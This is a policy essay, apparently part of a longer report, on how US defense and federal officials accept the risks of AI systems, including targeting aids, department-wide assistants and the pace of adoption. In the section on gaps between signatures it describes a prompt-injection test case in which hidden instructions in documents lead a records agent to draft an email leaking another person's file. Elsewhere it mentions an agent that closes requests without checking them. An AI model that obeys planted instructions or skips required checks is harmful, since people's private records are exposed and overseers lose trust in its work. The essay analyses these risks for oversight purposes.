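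M-25-21 takes nearly the opposite approach, directing agencies to place risk acceptance at the lowest appropriate level. This speeds up decisions, and the word "appropriate" allows an agency to move a grave decision upward, but no rule requires it to. The safety process requires a more senior official to accept high risks, so a program manager who is behind schedule cannot personally accept one to save time.

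The officials who accept the risk buy the system but do not use it in combat. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* quotes the standard as requiring a user representative to take part in the process throughout the system's life and to formally concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. This divides the mission-owner role between an acquisition official, who makes the decision, and the user representative, who knows how people will really use the system.

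The standard is still current. NDIA slides from 2023 show a joint working group planning a successor, MIL-STD-882F, but the Department of the Air Force's safety supplement *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, dated May 1, 2026, still cites the 2012 version.

### An AI aid that flags possible targets

In a hypothetical case, an AI aid analyzes drone video and draws a red box around any vehicle it classifies as hostile. An operator looks at each box and decides whether to report the vehicle to the officers who plan strikes. The hazard is that the aid flags a friendly vehicle, nobody notices the error, and a strike kills the crew. The severity is catastrophic, so the level of risk depends on the probability. The numbers that follow are invented.

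Suppose the aid wrongly flags one friendly vehicle in 100. Operators catch 95 percent of these mistakes, and a check against the known positions of friendly forces catches 90 percent of the rest. The chance that any one friendly vehicle in view ends up under attack is then:

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

In the example figures in the standard's appendix, a probability between one in a thousand and one in a million is remote. A remote chance of a catastrophic outcome is a serious risk, which the program executive officer can accept. But the aid might see 10,000 friendly vehicles over its service life, and the chance of at least one such strike in that time is about 39 percent. Anything above one in ten counts as frequent, so the same aid now poses a high risk, and the decision goes to the acquisition executive. Unless someone fixes the unit of measurement beforehand, a program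 office that chooses whether to measure risk per vehicle or over the service life also chooses who signs.

The user representative can improve the estimate in a way that engineers cannot. She may know that on night shifts two operators watch 40 video feeds and approve most red boxes after a glance. If operators catch only half of the false flags, the expected number of friendly vehicles struck rises from 0.5 to 5 over the 10,000 sightings. She can withhold her concurrence until the unit limits how many feeds each operator watches. The mission-owner view depends on such knowledge, which a security assessment would have little reason to collect.

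However, the representative speaks for the people who use the aid, and the aid's errors may kill other people. If the aid mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one, nobody in the process represents the farmer. Similarly, M-25-21 requires agencies to offer the public a way to give feedback where appropriate, but members of the public have no power to concur or refuse.

Software gets an additional step. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), another set of conference slides, describes the analysis of software's contribution to risk as a mandatory part of the safety process. The reason is that software does not wear out at a measurable rate as a bearing does, so a failure probability is hard to defend. The team instead asks how much control the software has and places it in one of five categories:

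1. Autonomous: the software controls hazardous hardware, and nobody can intervene in time. The aid would fire the weapon itself.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software has control, but an independent safety mechanism has time to stop it. The aid would aim and fire after a delay in which that mechanism could cancel.
3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues commands or supplies critical information, and several independent checks guard against each hazard.
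4. Influential: the software informs an operator's decision, and no one has to act on its output to prevent an accident.
5. No safety impact.

The category and the severity together determine how much work the developers must do. For a catastrophic hazard, software in category 1 or 2 needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. Category 3 doesn't require the code analysis, and category 4 doesn't require the code or design analysis. The program office has reason to argue for category 4, and on paper it would have a case, since a human approves every target. But operators on the night shift approve nearly every box, so the aid has more influence over the outcome than category 4 suggests.

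Analyzing the code also reveals less about a neural network than about older software. The aid's tendency to confuse a friendly truck with a hostile one lies in billions of numbers set during training, so an engineer can read every line of the program that runs them without finding it. The standard deals sensibly with unfinished work. If the required tasks for the most demanding class are incomplete, the program must either pay to complete them or treat the software's contribution as a high risk, which a more senior official must accept. The federal security process has no equivalent rule for a model whose behavior nobody has tested.

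### Named risk owners in the United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence also separates responsibility for AI from responsibility for computer security. Its policy, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, relies on named people who own the risks of AI. It also has defence organizations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee how they apply the policy. An owner named early in a project can influence what the team builds and tests, whereas M-25-21 requires the signer only at the end, when the program office has spent its money and refusing would be expensive.

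### What developers owe

All these arrangements assume that someone in government should accept the risk. One argument is that, for misuse, much of the responsibility belongs to the company that made the model. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, made a version of this argument in June 2026. Stassis (2026) reported in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that Michael was concerned about companies releasing what he called "cyber weapons," with Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. Michael argued that the companies have a responsibility to be careful about how others could turn such models into weapons.

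The argument is strong because only the developer can train a model to refuse a dangerous request, and a developer with thousands of customers may notice a pattern of abuse that no single agency would see. An agency that buys the model can restrict accounts and read logs, but it usually cannot retrain the model.

Michael was speaking about releasing powerful models to the world, not about who signs for a federal system. A developer's care reduces the risk that reaches the agency, but only a government official can accept what remains. For example, an employee might use a department's assistant to build a profile of a former spouse. The developer can train the model to handle such requests cautiously, but does not know who works in the department, which files they have a reason to open, or who their former spouses are. Whether a developer must pay for any resulting harm is a separate legal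 question, covered in the section "Who answers when an authorized model fails."

Federal policy also limits what developers can do once a national security agency depends on their model. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A developer that discovers misuse could therefore not cut off the service without first persuading the agency, which might not agree that the use was wrong.

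Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes such a disagreement between Anthropic and the Defense Department. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to drop contract terms that barred its use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. Nguyen thinks the dispute left open who may set the limits, and he argues that Congress should. Until someone settles that question, a developer can more easily take responsibility for misuse by strangers than for misuse by its own customer.

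### Gaps between signatures

When several people share the risk, each may assume that another has covered the difficult part. The target aid might need an authorization for the system that hosts it, an acquisition official's acceptance of the safety risk, and a commander's decision to use it. The Defense Department has told authorizing officials that they are not responsible for model performance, so the first signer has a reason to ignore poor model performance, the failure that matters most. Officials can also collect the evidence for each decision separately. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from an Army safety office for aviation and missiles, lays out separate branches for safety certification and other certification, each with its own data.

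The more serious gap can open even when everyone is careful. Assessors of the agent that handles public records requests plant hidden instructions in 50 test documents, and three of the documents cause the agent to draft an email that would send out someone else's file. The authorizing official accepts this risk because an employee must release every outgoing email. Months later the records director, who has accepted the risk of the agent's mistakes, sees that employees almost never stop a message and removes the release step to save time. Deciding how to run the office is the director's job. Both officials acted reasonably on what they knew, but neither accepted the risk the agency now runs, which is that a stranger can obtain someone else's file by hiding instructions in a document.

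M-25-21 gives agencies some ways to prevent this. Larger agencies must have an AI governance board with members from cybersecurity, privacy, legal and program offices. Vought also tells agencies to coordinate their compliance work and to update their authorization processes for AI where necessary, but he does not require either signer to read the other's file.

Supporters of the mission-owner view can reasonably reply that the mission owner should sign last and accept the combined risk. The authorizing official would first list each assumption behind the security decision, including that an employee releases the emails. The mission owner would receive that list with the test results and the independent reviewer's comments, and would agree not to change any listed assumption without going back to the authorizing official. The records director would then have known that the release step was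 a security control and not just a slow office procedure. Agencies could do this under the present rules, since nothing in M-25-21 prevents it. However, the program director would have to understand a security file, and the director's superiors would have to allow enough time to read it.

The reply works best for a model used for one task, and is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant that a whole department uses to draft letters, summarize case files and write code. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys and runs shared services for other agencies, launched USAi.gov, a platform meant to spread general-purpose AI across the federal government. Each office that uses such a platform can own the risk of its own tasks, but none owns the risk that an unnoticed flaw gives hundreds of offices the same wrong answer at once. An agency could make its Chief AI Officer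 the owner for every use, but the case for moving the decision was that the new owner would know the subject better, and a Chief AI Officer would know little more about veterans' appeals than the authorizing official does.

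## The view that no official can yet accept this risk meaningfully

Neither the authorizing official nor any mission owner knows all the work that depends on an assistant shared by a whole department. On this view, nobody can accept the assistant's behavioral risk in more than a formal sense. The official's signature would still satisfy Circular A-130, but the official would be signing without understanding the risk.

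For an acceptance to be more than a signature, it has to meet four conditions:

1. Understanding: the signer knows what he or she is accepting.
2. Refusal: the signer could say no.
3. Limits: the signer can cap the harm that might follow.
4. Standing: the signer has the right to accept the risk for the people exposed to it.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004) that officials are responsible for an outcome insofar as they cause it and do not act in ignorance or under compulsion. An official who signs without understanding the risk therefore has the excuse of ignorance from the start, and one who signs without any real chance to refuse has the excuse of compulsion.

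### Understanding a model with no fixed task

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The difference matters because a business that knows the probability of every outcome can spread its losses over many ventures and treat them as a fixed cost.

If the veterans' assistant answers 200,000 questions a year about deadlines and gets one in 400 wrong, the agency should expect about 500 wrong answers a year. If the errors are independent, the total will nearly always fall between 450 and 550. This is risk in Knight's sense, and the agency can budget for clerks to find and correct the errors.

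Nobody can do this calculation for the department-wide assistant, because there is no list of possible outcomes, let alone a probability for each. Employees use it for tasks as different as shortening a press release and summarizing a medical file, and they will keep finding new uses. The errors also may not be independent. If there were a one in 400 chance each year that a hidden flaw made every answer about deadlines wrong, the average would still be 500 wrong answers a year, but the agency would see none in most years and 200,000 in a bad one. Knight thought a firm could also spread losses across business in general, but that would not help if every agency rented the same model.

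In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that test scores do not give officials the information they need to accept this risk meaningfully, because nobody can show a system to be safe in general. Aviation regulators, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no general test for vehicles. By the same reasoning, an official can learn very little from a model's high score on general puzzles about how it will perform in target selection or intelligence work.

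Khlaaf and West also worry about AI companies borrowing terms from safety engineering. In that field, a "safety case" is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting, and it has to meet a stated threshold. On one common scale, the lowest level lets a safety function fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and the highest 0.001 to 0.01 percent. AI companies have used the same term for much looser claims, such as that a model will not cause a catastrophe, without giving a number or defining "catastrophe." An official who sees the familiar term in an authorization package may approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety."

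This part of the argument is convincing for the department-wide assistant but much less so for the veterans' assistant, which has a single task that an agency can describe and test. The section "Whether the risk of model behavior can be estimated" covers how far testing can go.

### Refusing when many people have already said yes

A new system cannot start without the official's signature, so on paper the official has strong power to refuse. But suppose the department's leaders have announced a launch date, the licenses are paid for, another agency has completed the security assessment, and every control in the package works. An official who distrusts the model's answers cannot cite a failed test, because nobody was required to test those answers, and it would take unusual confidence to refuse on a hunch.

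Many other people will also have shaped the result. A company trained the model, a procurement office chose it, assessors tested the servers, managers encouraged staff to use it, and an employee copied its answer into a letter. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organization, and he thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility.

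In a later article, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) describes "taking responsibility" as a familiar ritual after which the leader typically suffers few consequences and the search for other responsible people often stops. An authorization signed before any failure could have the same effect. The vendor, the managers and the assessors could all point to the official who accepted the risk, who could in turn point to a package that contained nothing alarming.

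Thompson thinks investigators can often find individuals at fault if they describe the failure narrowly enough. Nobody may be to blame for all the damage from an oil spill, but someone skipped a usual precaution when drilling the well. Likewise, someone may have let a benefits office use the assistant for legal questions without testing it on any. He still accepts that the harm can be greater than everyone's faults combined.

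Braham and van Hees distinguish two kinds of "many hands" situations. In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, at least some of those responsible are responsible for different features of the outcome. Dividing risk acceptance between a security official and a mission owner deliberately fragments responsibility. The records office that dropped its email check came closer to a void, because neither official had accepted the danger that resulted.

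### Limiting harm from a system that no one fully controls

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the best-known argument that nobody can be held responsible for what some machines do. It starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes this control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. When the operator switches the machine on, she signals that she accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

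No manual fully describes how a machine that learns will behave. Matthias imagines an elevator that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's operator could have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for the elevator's behavior, and he calls the resulting lack of a responsible party the responsibility gap.

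Authorizing a system is similar to switching on a machine, with the authorization package serving as the manual, but the package may not describe how the model will respond to a request. Part of Matthias's argument assumes that machines keep learning while they work, and many language models do not change between the vendor's updates. However, his other point, that people can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it, applies fully to these models, as it does to the targeting aid.

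The official can still restrict what the assistant may reach or send, which limits harm from its own actions. These limits work poorly when an employee pastes a false summary into a memo, because the memo circulates under the employee's name and no system log records what happens next. Requiring an expert to check every answer would catch more mistakes. Matthias considers this remedy for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, and rejects it because anyone who had a pathologist would not need the program. A department is better placed because its staff could check the answers that matter most, but someone would first have to identify them.

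If the official cannot control the harm, a signature may only determine who gets blamed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how this happens to people who work with automated systems. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with limited control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the flight computer handed control to the pilots without its usual protections against a stall. The crew had spent much of their careers monitoring automated flight. They misread confusing alarms, and one of them kept pulling the nose up when he should have lowered it. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze. The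 French investigation found several causes, including the crew's training and the way the aircraft presented information, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

Elish traces part of the problem to the rules. US regulations have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Regulators certify an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, but no certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot. Federal authorization is uncomfortably similar, because Circular A-130 also names one responsible person whatever the system does, and an authorization covers a system with a defined boundary. Elish asks how anyone could certify "an unbounded system" but does not answer the question.

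Elish's evidence concerns people at the controls, however, while an authorizing official signs months earlier and has time to ask questions. In a federal office, the closer parallel to the pilot is the clerk who sent the letter. She also describes a case where the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, software errors in a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 led technicians to give patients massive overdoses. The public learned of this nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Wrong deadlines might also come to light slowly, so it is far from certain that the official would be blamed.

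### Accepting risk for other people

The official who accepts a risk is rarely the person it harms. Circular A-130 gives officials the legal power to accept risk to individuals and to the Nation, but that may not be enough to make their acceptance meaningful when the public has never discussed how much of this risk it will tolerate.

Khlaaf and West base this objection on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated measuring a risk, which is a job for experts, from deciding how much of it to tolerate. He thought that in a democracy this decision should reflect public values, and that a society that lets its technical experts decide is moving toward autocracy. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in ordinary life.

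Starr also noticed that people do not simply add up harm. They may consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each. An error rate does not show this difference. An assistant that delays 365 payments by a day and one that costs a single veteran a year's income may look equally harmful in a table of days lost.

No public body has set a comparable threshold for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have set their own instead, using the race with China and speculative dangers to justify lower standards. In military systems, this means that private organizations judge how many deaths are acceptable. An official who adopts a vendor's threshold would then be giving it public authority, even though no public body set it.

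The charge fits the companies better than it fits officials, who act under laws that Congress passed and answer to elected leaders. Three federal agencies have also issued guidance on agents that take significant actions nobody instructed, which dates Khlaaf and West's earlier treatment of worries about what models might do on their own as largely speculative. Public debate in the United States would not give anyone standing to accept risk for a foreign farmer whose truck a targeting aid mistakes for a military one, though Khlaaf and West do ask that the debate cover whom safety protects and under which law. They also concede that agreeing on thresholds can take decades, and an official with a launch date has to decide sooner.

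### Replies to the four conditions

The most direct reply is that officials constantly accept risks nobody has measured, such as the undiscovered flaws in an email server. Knight's view can support this reply, because he thought people generally act on opinion and partial knowledge. If meaningful acceptance required a probability for every outcome, hardly any government decision would qualify.

This refutes a strict version of the first condition, but not a weaker one. The official who signs for the email server knows roughly what it is for and what an intruder could do with it. With the department-wide assistant, the official may not know what staff will use it for, and so may be unable to name the worst likely result, let alone put a number on it.

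*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a related reply by the philosophers Simpson and Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse although nobody is at fault, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms, provided its makers keep failures as low as technology allows and minimize the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but that its meaning for AI is the point in dispute. They add that a standard of technical feasibility would leave the decision to engineers, which is close to what Khlaaf and West fear.

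Another reply is that people can take responsibility for things they do not control. A dog's owner can promise to pay for whatever the dog breaks without knowing what that will be. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further and argue that a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission can be culpable if it unlawfully kills civilians, although the commander could not have foreseen those particular deaths. Thompson similarly argues that competent officials should anticipate common patterns of failure, even if they cannot foresee who will make which mistake.

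This is a good answer to Matthias, since an official who knows that a model sometimes invents facts cannot claim to be surprised when it does. But it works only if the official was free to refuse. An official who wasn't is in much the same position as Elish's pilots. What the official takes on also matters, because a duty to explain the failure, correct it and help the people harmed is much more useful to a veteran who missed a deadline than a statement of regret.

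The third reply is that refusing the assistant also exposes people to risk. Veterans would still depend on busy phone lines and tired clerks, and nobody asked them to accept that risk either. Even Matthias thinks society cannot realistically do without learning machines. The reply weakens the objection about standing, because the official chooses on other people's behalf either way. It can justify signing under poor conditions, but it does not help the official understand the model or limit the damage.

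### Dividing the responsibility gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps with different causes, so an agency could narrow one while another stayed open. The last column below applies their distinctions to the department-wide assistant.

| Gap | What is missing | What the department could do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | Tell the signer the model's known limits and protect the power to refuse |
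| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part in a decision | Train employees to explain how they used an answer |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain the decision to the public | Keep that duty with a public official, not the vendor |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to carry it out | Name someone to watch how staff use the model, with power to stop a use |

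They warn that the gaps are connected and that a purely technical or legal fix will leave some of them open. A compensation fund, for instance, could pay the veteran back without giving anyone a reason to prevent the next error. Their proposal includes a condition they call tracing. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design, development or use must understand what the system can and cannot do, and must recognize that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

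An authorizing official could meet that condition for the veterans' assistant after some study. For the department-wide assistant, meeting it would probably take a different person for each important use. Thompson proposes a similar remedy for the problem of many hands, in which an organization names overseers in advance to monitor its structure and correct defects. He admits that this adds more hands, but their duties would be more precise. He also thinks it requires new posts, because adding a line to busy officials' job descriptions would not be enough.

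### Evidence and values

Evidence can settle much of the dispute about whether an official can understand the risk and limit it. Tests can show how often a model fails at a given task, and a trial can show whether a daily cap or a human check contains the damage. Whether an official can refuse is also a factual question, but it depends on the agency rather than the model. Useful evidence would include how often officials have turned down systems their superiors wanted, and what happened to those officials afterward. For all three conditions, values matter mainly in deciding how much understanding, protection or freedom to refuse is enough.

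Who has standing to accept a risk depends mostly on values. Surveys can record what the public thinks, but no test result, even a perfect measurement of the assistant's error rate, can establish who may accept a risk to a veteran or a foreign civilian, or whether one grave injury is worse than hundreds of small ones.

The case against meaningful acceptance is therefore strongest when a single signature covers every use of a general-purpose model. An agency could address much of this objection by authorizing the shared system for low-stakes work and requiring a separate acceptance for each use that could seriously harm someone. The signer would then have a specific task to understand and an identifiable group of people to consult, and could refuse that use without shutting down the whole assistant. This would take longer than one approval for the whole department, so people would wait longer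 for the assistant.

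## The view that delay is the larger risk

While an AI assistant awaits approval, people work without it, and in a military department the delay could lead to deaths. An analyst may find a warning an hour late because no model helped sort the messages. No one formally accepts responsibility for that loss, and superiors rarely blame the official whose delay caused it. Holders of this view conclude that the authorization process favors refusal and that leaders should counter that by encouraging approval.

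Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took this position in an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the side that learns fastest will win. In his view, commercial models improve so quickly that a force using models even a few months old has fallen behind. He therefore wants officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

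The White House said in June that competitors already use AI for military and intelligence work with little regard for human oversight. In September the department's top AI officer answered calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

The argument is older than language models. The Defense Innovation Board (2019), which advises the defense secretary, called the department's slow software development itself a leading source of risk because it kept needed tools from troops.

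Delay can also increase behavioral risk. If a new model makes fewer mistakes than the one it would replace, delaying it means more mistakes in the meantime. Employees who cannot get an approved assistant may also paste their work into an unapproved one. These arguments are harder to dismiss than the one about the race with China, because they apply even to an official who cares only about how models behave.

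### What "imperfect alignment" could mean

Hegseth does not define "imperfect alignment." If he means the term in its technical sense, he is telling the department to tolerate some misalignment, such as an agent that closes records requests without checking them, rather than wait.

The phrase could also refer to a mismatch between what the department wants and the limits a company builds into its model, but the department's leaders do not tolerate that mismatch. Hegseth demands models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, described to Defense One (2026) an AI agent that suddenly stopped working because of its maker's safeguards, and called that "a risk I cannot take."

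A third possibility is that Hegseth meant bureaucratic alignment, in which every office and policy agrees before anyone acts. Elsewhere in the memo he uses "align" only for matching policies to one another, and the sentence appears in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates. If so, he was accepting some disorder among offices and making no judgment about models.

The technical meaning is the most likely one in a strategy about AI, and many officials will read it that way. But that reading does not cancel the department's other commitments. Michael said that the AI ethics principles from the first Trump administration, which cover development, testing and deployment, still apply.

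### How the strategy shortens the wait

Hegseth directs the chief digital and AI officer to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting this target is to be a primary criterion in future purchases of models. An authorizing official who is still waiting for test results on day 29 will be the visible cause of a missed target, even though the target does not require the official to sign by day 30. The section "Whether an acceptance stays valid when the model changes" discusses how such frequent updates affect an earlier acceptance.

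The White House's June memorandum calls for frontier models "without delay." Its public text sets no 30-day deadline, although *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) attributes one to it.

Hegseth also wants faster reciprocity. If the Army has authorized a hosted assistant that the Navy wants to use, the Navy's official can read the Army's authorization package, check that the Navy's network and data are similar enough, and authorize it without repeating the tests. Reciprocity saves the most time when two offices would otherwise run the same scan on the same servers. It is less reliable for the assistant's behavior, which depends on the task. The Army may have tested the assistant on travel forms, while the Navy's staff want it to summarize medical files.

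Finally, the strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the department's research and engineering chief. The board can waive requirements not set by statute and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports that it can take them to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's advice to contractors, predicts that the board will shorten the time for testing and authorization.

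### What the board can waive

Hegseth did not list the requirements that the board may waive, but the origin of each rule gives a fair indication.

| Requirement | Origin | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect systems in proportion to possible harm, assess risks and test safeguards at least yearly | FISMA | No |
| Have a senior official authorize each system and accept its risk | Circular A-130 | Not on its own authority, because OMB issued the circular |
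| Complete an impact assessment for high-impact AI outside national security systems | M-25-21 | No; the waiver power belongs to the Chief AI Officer |
| Give authorizing officials training and relevant expertise | Instruction 8510.01 | Yes |
| Set performance benchmarks for AI and verify them before deployment | Accelerated Mission Software | Yes |

The requirement for a signed authorization comes from OMB's circular, not from FISMA itself. But FISMA gives the defense secretary OMB's policymaking powers over Defense Department systems whose compromise would have a debilitating effect on the department's mission. Hegseth may therefore have more freedom to change the procedure for those systems than for an ordinary payroll system.

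This division is awkward for behavioral risk because most of the detailed rules on testing what a model does are the department's own, and the board could set them aside. The duty to guard systems against intruders, by contrast, is protected by statute. A presidential order that the board cannot waive does require rigorous testing of AI for national security, but its public text does not specify how much testing is enough.

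A waiver is also different from an acceptance of risk. If the board waives a test, the authorizing official must still decide whether to accept the risk and cannot hand that decision to the board. The official then has less evidence and one fewer rule to cite when refusing.

### Results since January

The board's record is hard to judge from outside. Kane and Chaudhry credit the department with the long-overdue removal of barriers but do not name a requirement that the board waived. The department does not appear to have published a list of the board's waivers, whereas M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of theirs.

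Hegseth also gave seven flagship projects six months, until July, to show initial results. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the deadline and has not commented on the projects' status.

One of the seven, GenAI.mil, has spread quickly. The department launched this platform for commercial AI models in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. According to DefenseScoop (2026), Michael counted 80,000 AI users in the department that month and 1.5 million people on the platform by June. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that a senior official in September put the number at 1.7 million out of 3 million personnel, about half a million of whom used generative AI nearly every day. That total may have been out of date, since Fortune (2026) had reported the same figure three weeks earlier and Graham reported more than 2 million users in a single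 week. Staff had built 100,000 agents on the platform by April. The department plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

These figures show demand for the tools, but not how much time the tools save or how often they are wrong. If half a million people each asked one question a day and one answer in 400 was wrong (an invented rate), they would receive 1,250 wrong answers a day. Supporters could fairly reply that the same people made mistakes before they had the platform.

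New suppliers have taken much longer than 30 days to arrive. Hegseth said on January 12 that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil that month. OpenAI announced on February 9, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), that ChatGPT would join too. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both became available on August 31. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini are all cleared at Impact Level 5, which covers the handling of sensitive unclassified data, not the quality of their answers.

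Authorization was not always the obstacle. The department had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude but dropped the plan during a dispute with the company over limits on use. Vincent reports that a federal judge ruled in late August that the department's actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless." The department's leaders chose to go without a leading model rather than accept its maker's terms, so even they do not always treat delay as the greater risk.

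### The September software procedures

In its September instruction on software, the Department of War pursues speed partly by adding automated checks. Authorizing officials must accept standard evidence for reciprocity, and that evidence has to identify the remaining risks and known weaknesses, which helps an official who did not see the original tests. Teams must still arrange periodic independent government tests of how well their software withstands attack.

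Several rules concern software that developers write with the help of AI:

- Developers remain accountable for the security and functioning of AI-generated code.
- A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety.
- The evidence must include a record of the AI models, versions and significant datasets that the team used to generate or test the software.
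- For the department's proprietary software, teams may use only AI tools that have formal cybersecurity approval and whose developers followed the requirements in the department's AI tailoring guide.

The last rule makes the otherwise advisory guide binding for these tools. Officials may therefore have more AI tools to approve while repeating fewer assessments.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes the accountability rule to mean that personnel could be in trouble if things go badly. But under the rule, the authorizing official still accepts the risk, not the developers. If AI-written code causes a payroll system to fail, the official is accountable for having let the system run, even though the developer is accountable for the code.

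The department also tells its components to delegate decisions to "the lowest practical level." Components can delegate technical choices this way, but not the authorizing official's signature.

### How long authorization takes and what delay costs

Mitchell (2026) writes in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the authorization process "often stretches on for months." Since October 23, vendors with a department access card have been able to submit code to the Army's Project Gatekeeper, which checks it against Army standards in near-real time. The Army's acting chief information officer wants companies to get a "green check mark" within minutes. David Wright, chief architect of the Army's Software and Innovation Center, says the aim is not to lessen the security requirements.

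The wait for ChatGPT fits Mitchell's description. Nearly seven months passed between OpenAI's announcement and the launch, and Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the approval followed months of security testing. But the vendor and the department also had to prepare for the launch, and an updated version of a model already on the platform could arrive much sooner.

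This evidence is thin because it consists of a reporter's general description and a few dates, with no average and no breakdown of how the time was spent. The breakdown matters because two months of testing might reveal a serious flaw, but leaving a package unread for two months makes no one safer. Gatekeeper targets the time packages spend unread and automates some of the testing, but it does little to address model behavior, which a code scan does not test.

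The harm from delay is even harder to establish. A striking public example of what AI can add comes from this year's campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Operations moved at more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A commander without such a tool would have worked more slowly. But the number of targets does not show how many were correct or what the extra speed achieved.

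An official can still compare the two costs for a particular system. More testing is worth the wait when

*p* × *H* > *b* × *t*,

where *p* is the chance that testing finds a serious flaw in time to fix it, *H* is the harm the flaw would otherwise do, *b* is the system's monthly benefit and *t* is the number of months of extra testing.

Suppose a model that predicts truck failures would prevent five breakdowns a month, and two more months of testing would have a 5 percent chance of catching a flaw that would cause 100 breakdowns. Waiting would allow ten breakdowns and prevent an average of five, so the official should deploy the model. If the chance of catching the flaw were 20 percent, waiting would prevent an average of 20, and the official should test first. Hegseth's claim is therefore true of only some systems. The answer can depend on the chance that testing will catch a serious flaw,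 which the official may not know.

Haste can also be self-defeating. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has identified how it fails, and then work around it. They note that on May 1 the department went from one approved frontier AI vendor on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation facilities, staff or legal capacity. This is a good reason to expand testing, which could make the 30-day target safer to keep.

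### Whether one judgment can cover every system

Critics can object that Hegseth has already answered a question that the authorizing official must answer separately for each system. His flagship projects include a general office assistant and a network of agents for battle management that extends to "kill chain execution," the process of finding and striking a target. The two projects carry very different risks. If delay is always worse than imperfect alignment, no test result could justify refusing or postponing either project, and the official's review would be a formality.

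Supporters reply that leaders have always set risk tolerance. In the first step of the RMF, an agency decides how much risk it will accept, before any official reviews a system's authorization package. Commanders accept dangers in war that they would reject in peacetime. Supporters add that Hegseth answers to the president and Congress, so he has a better claim to set the department's tolerance than a security official who is personally cautious.

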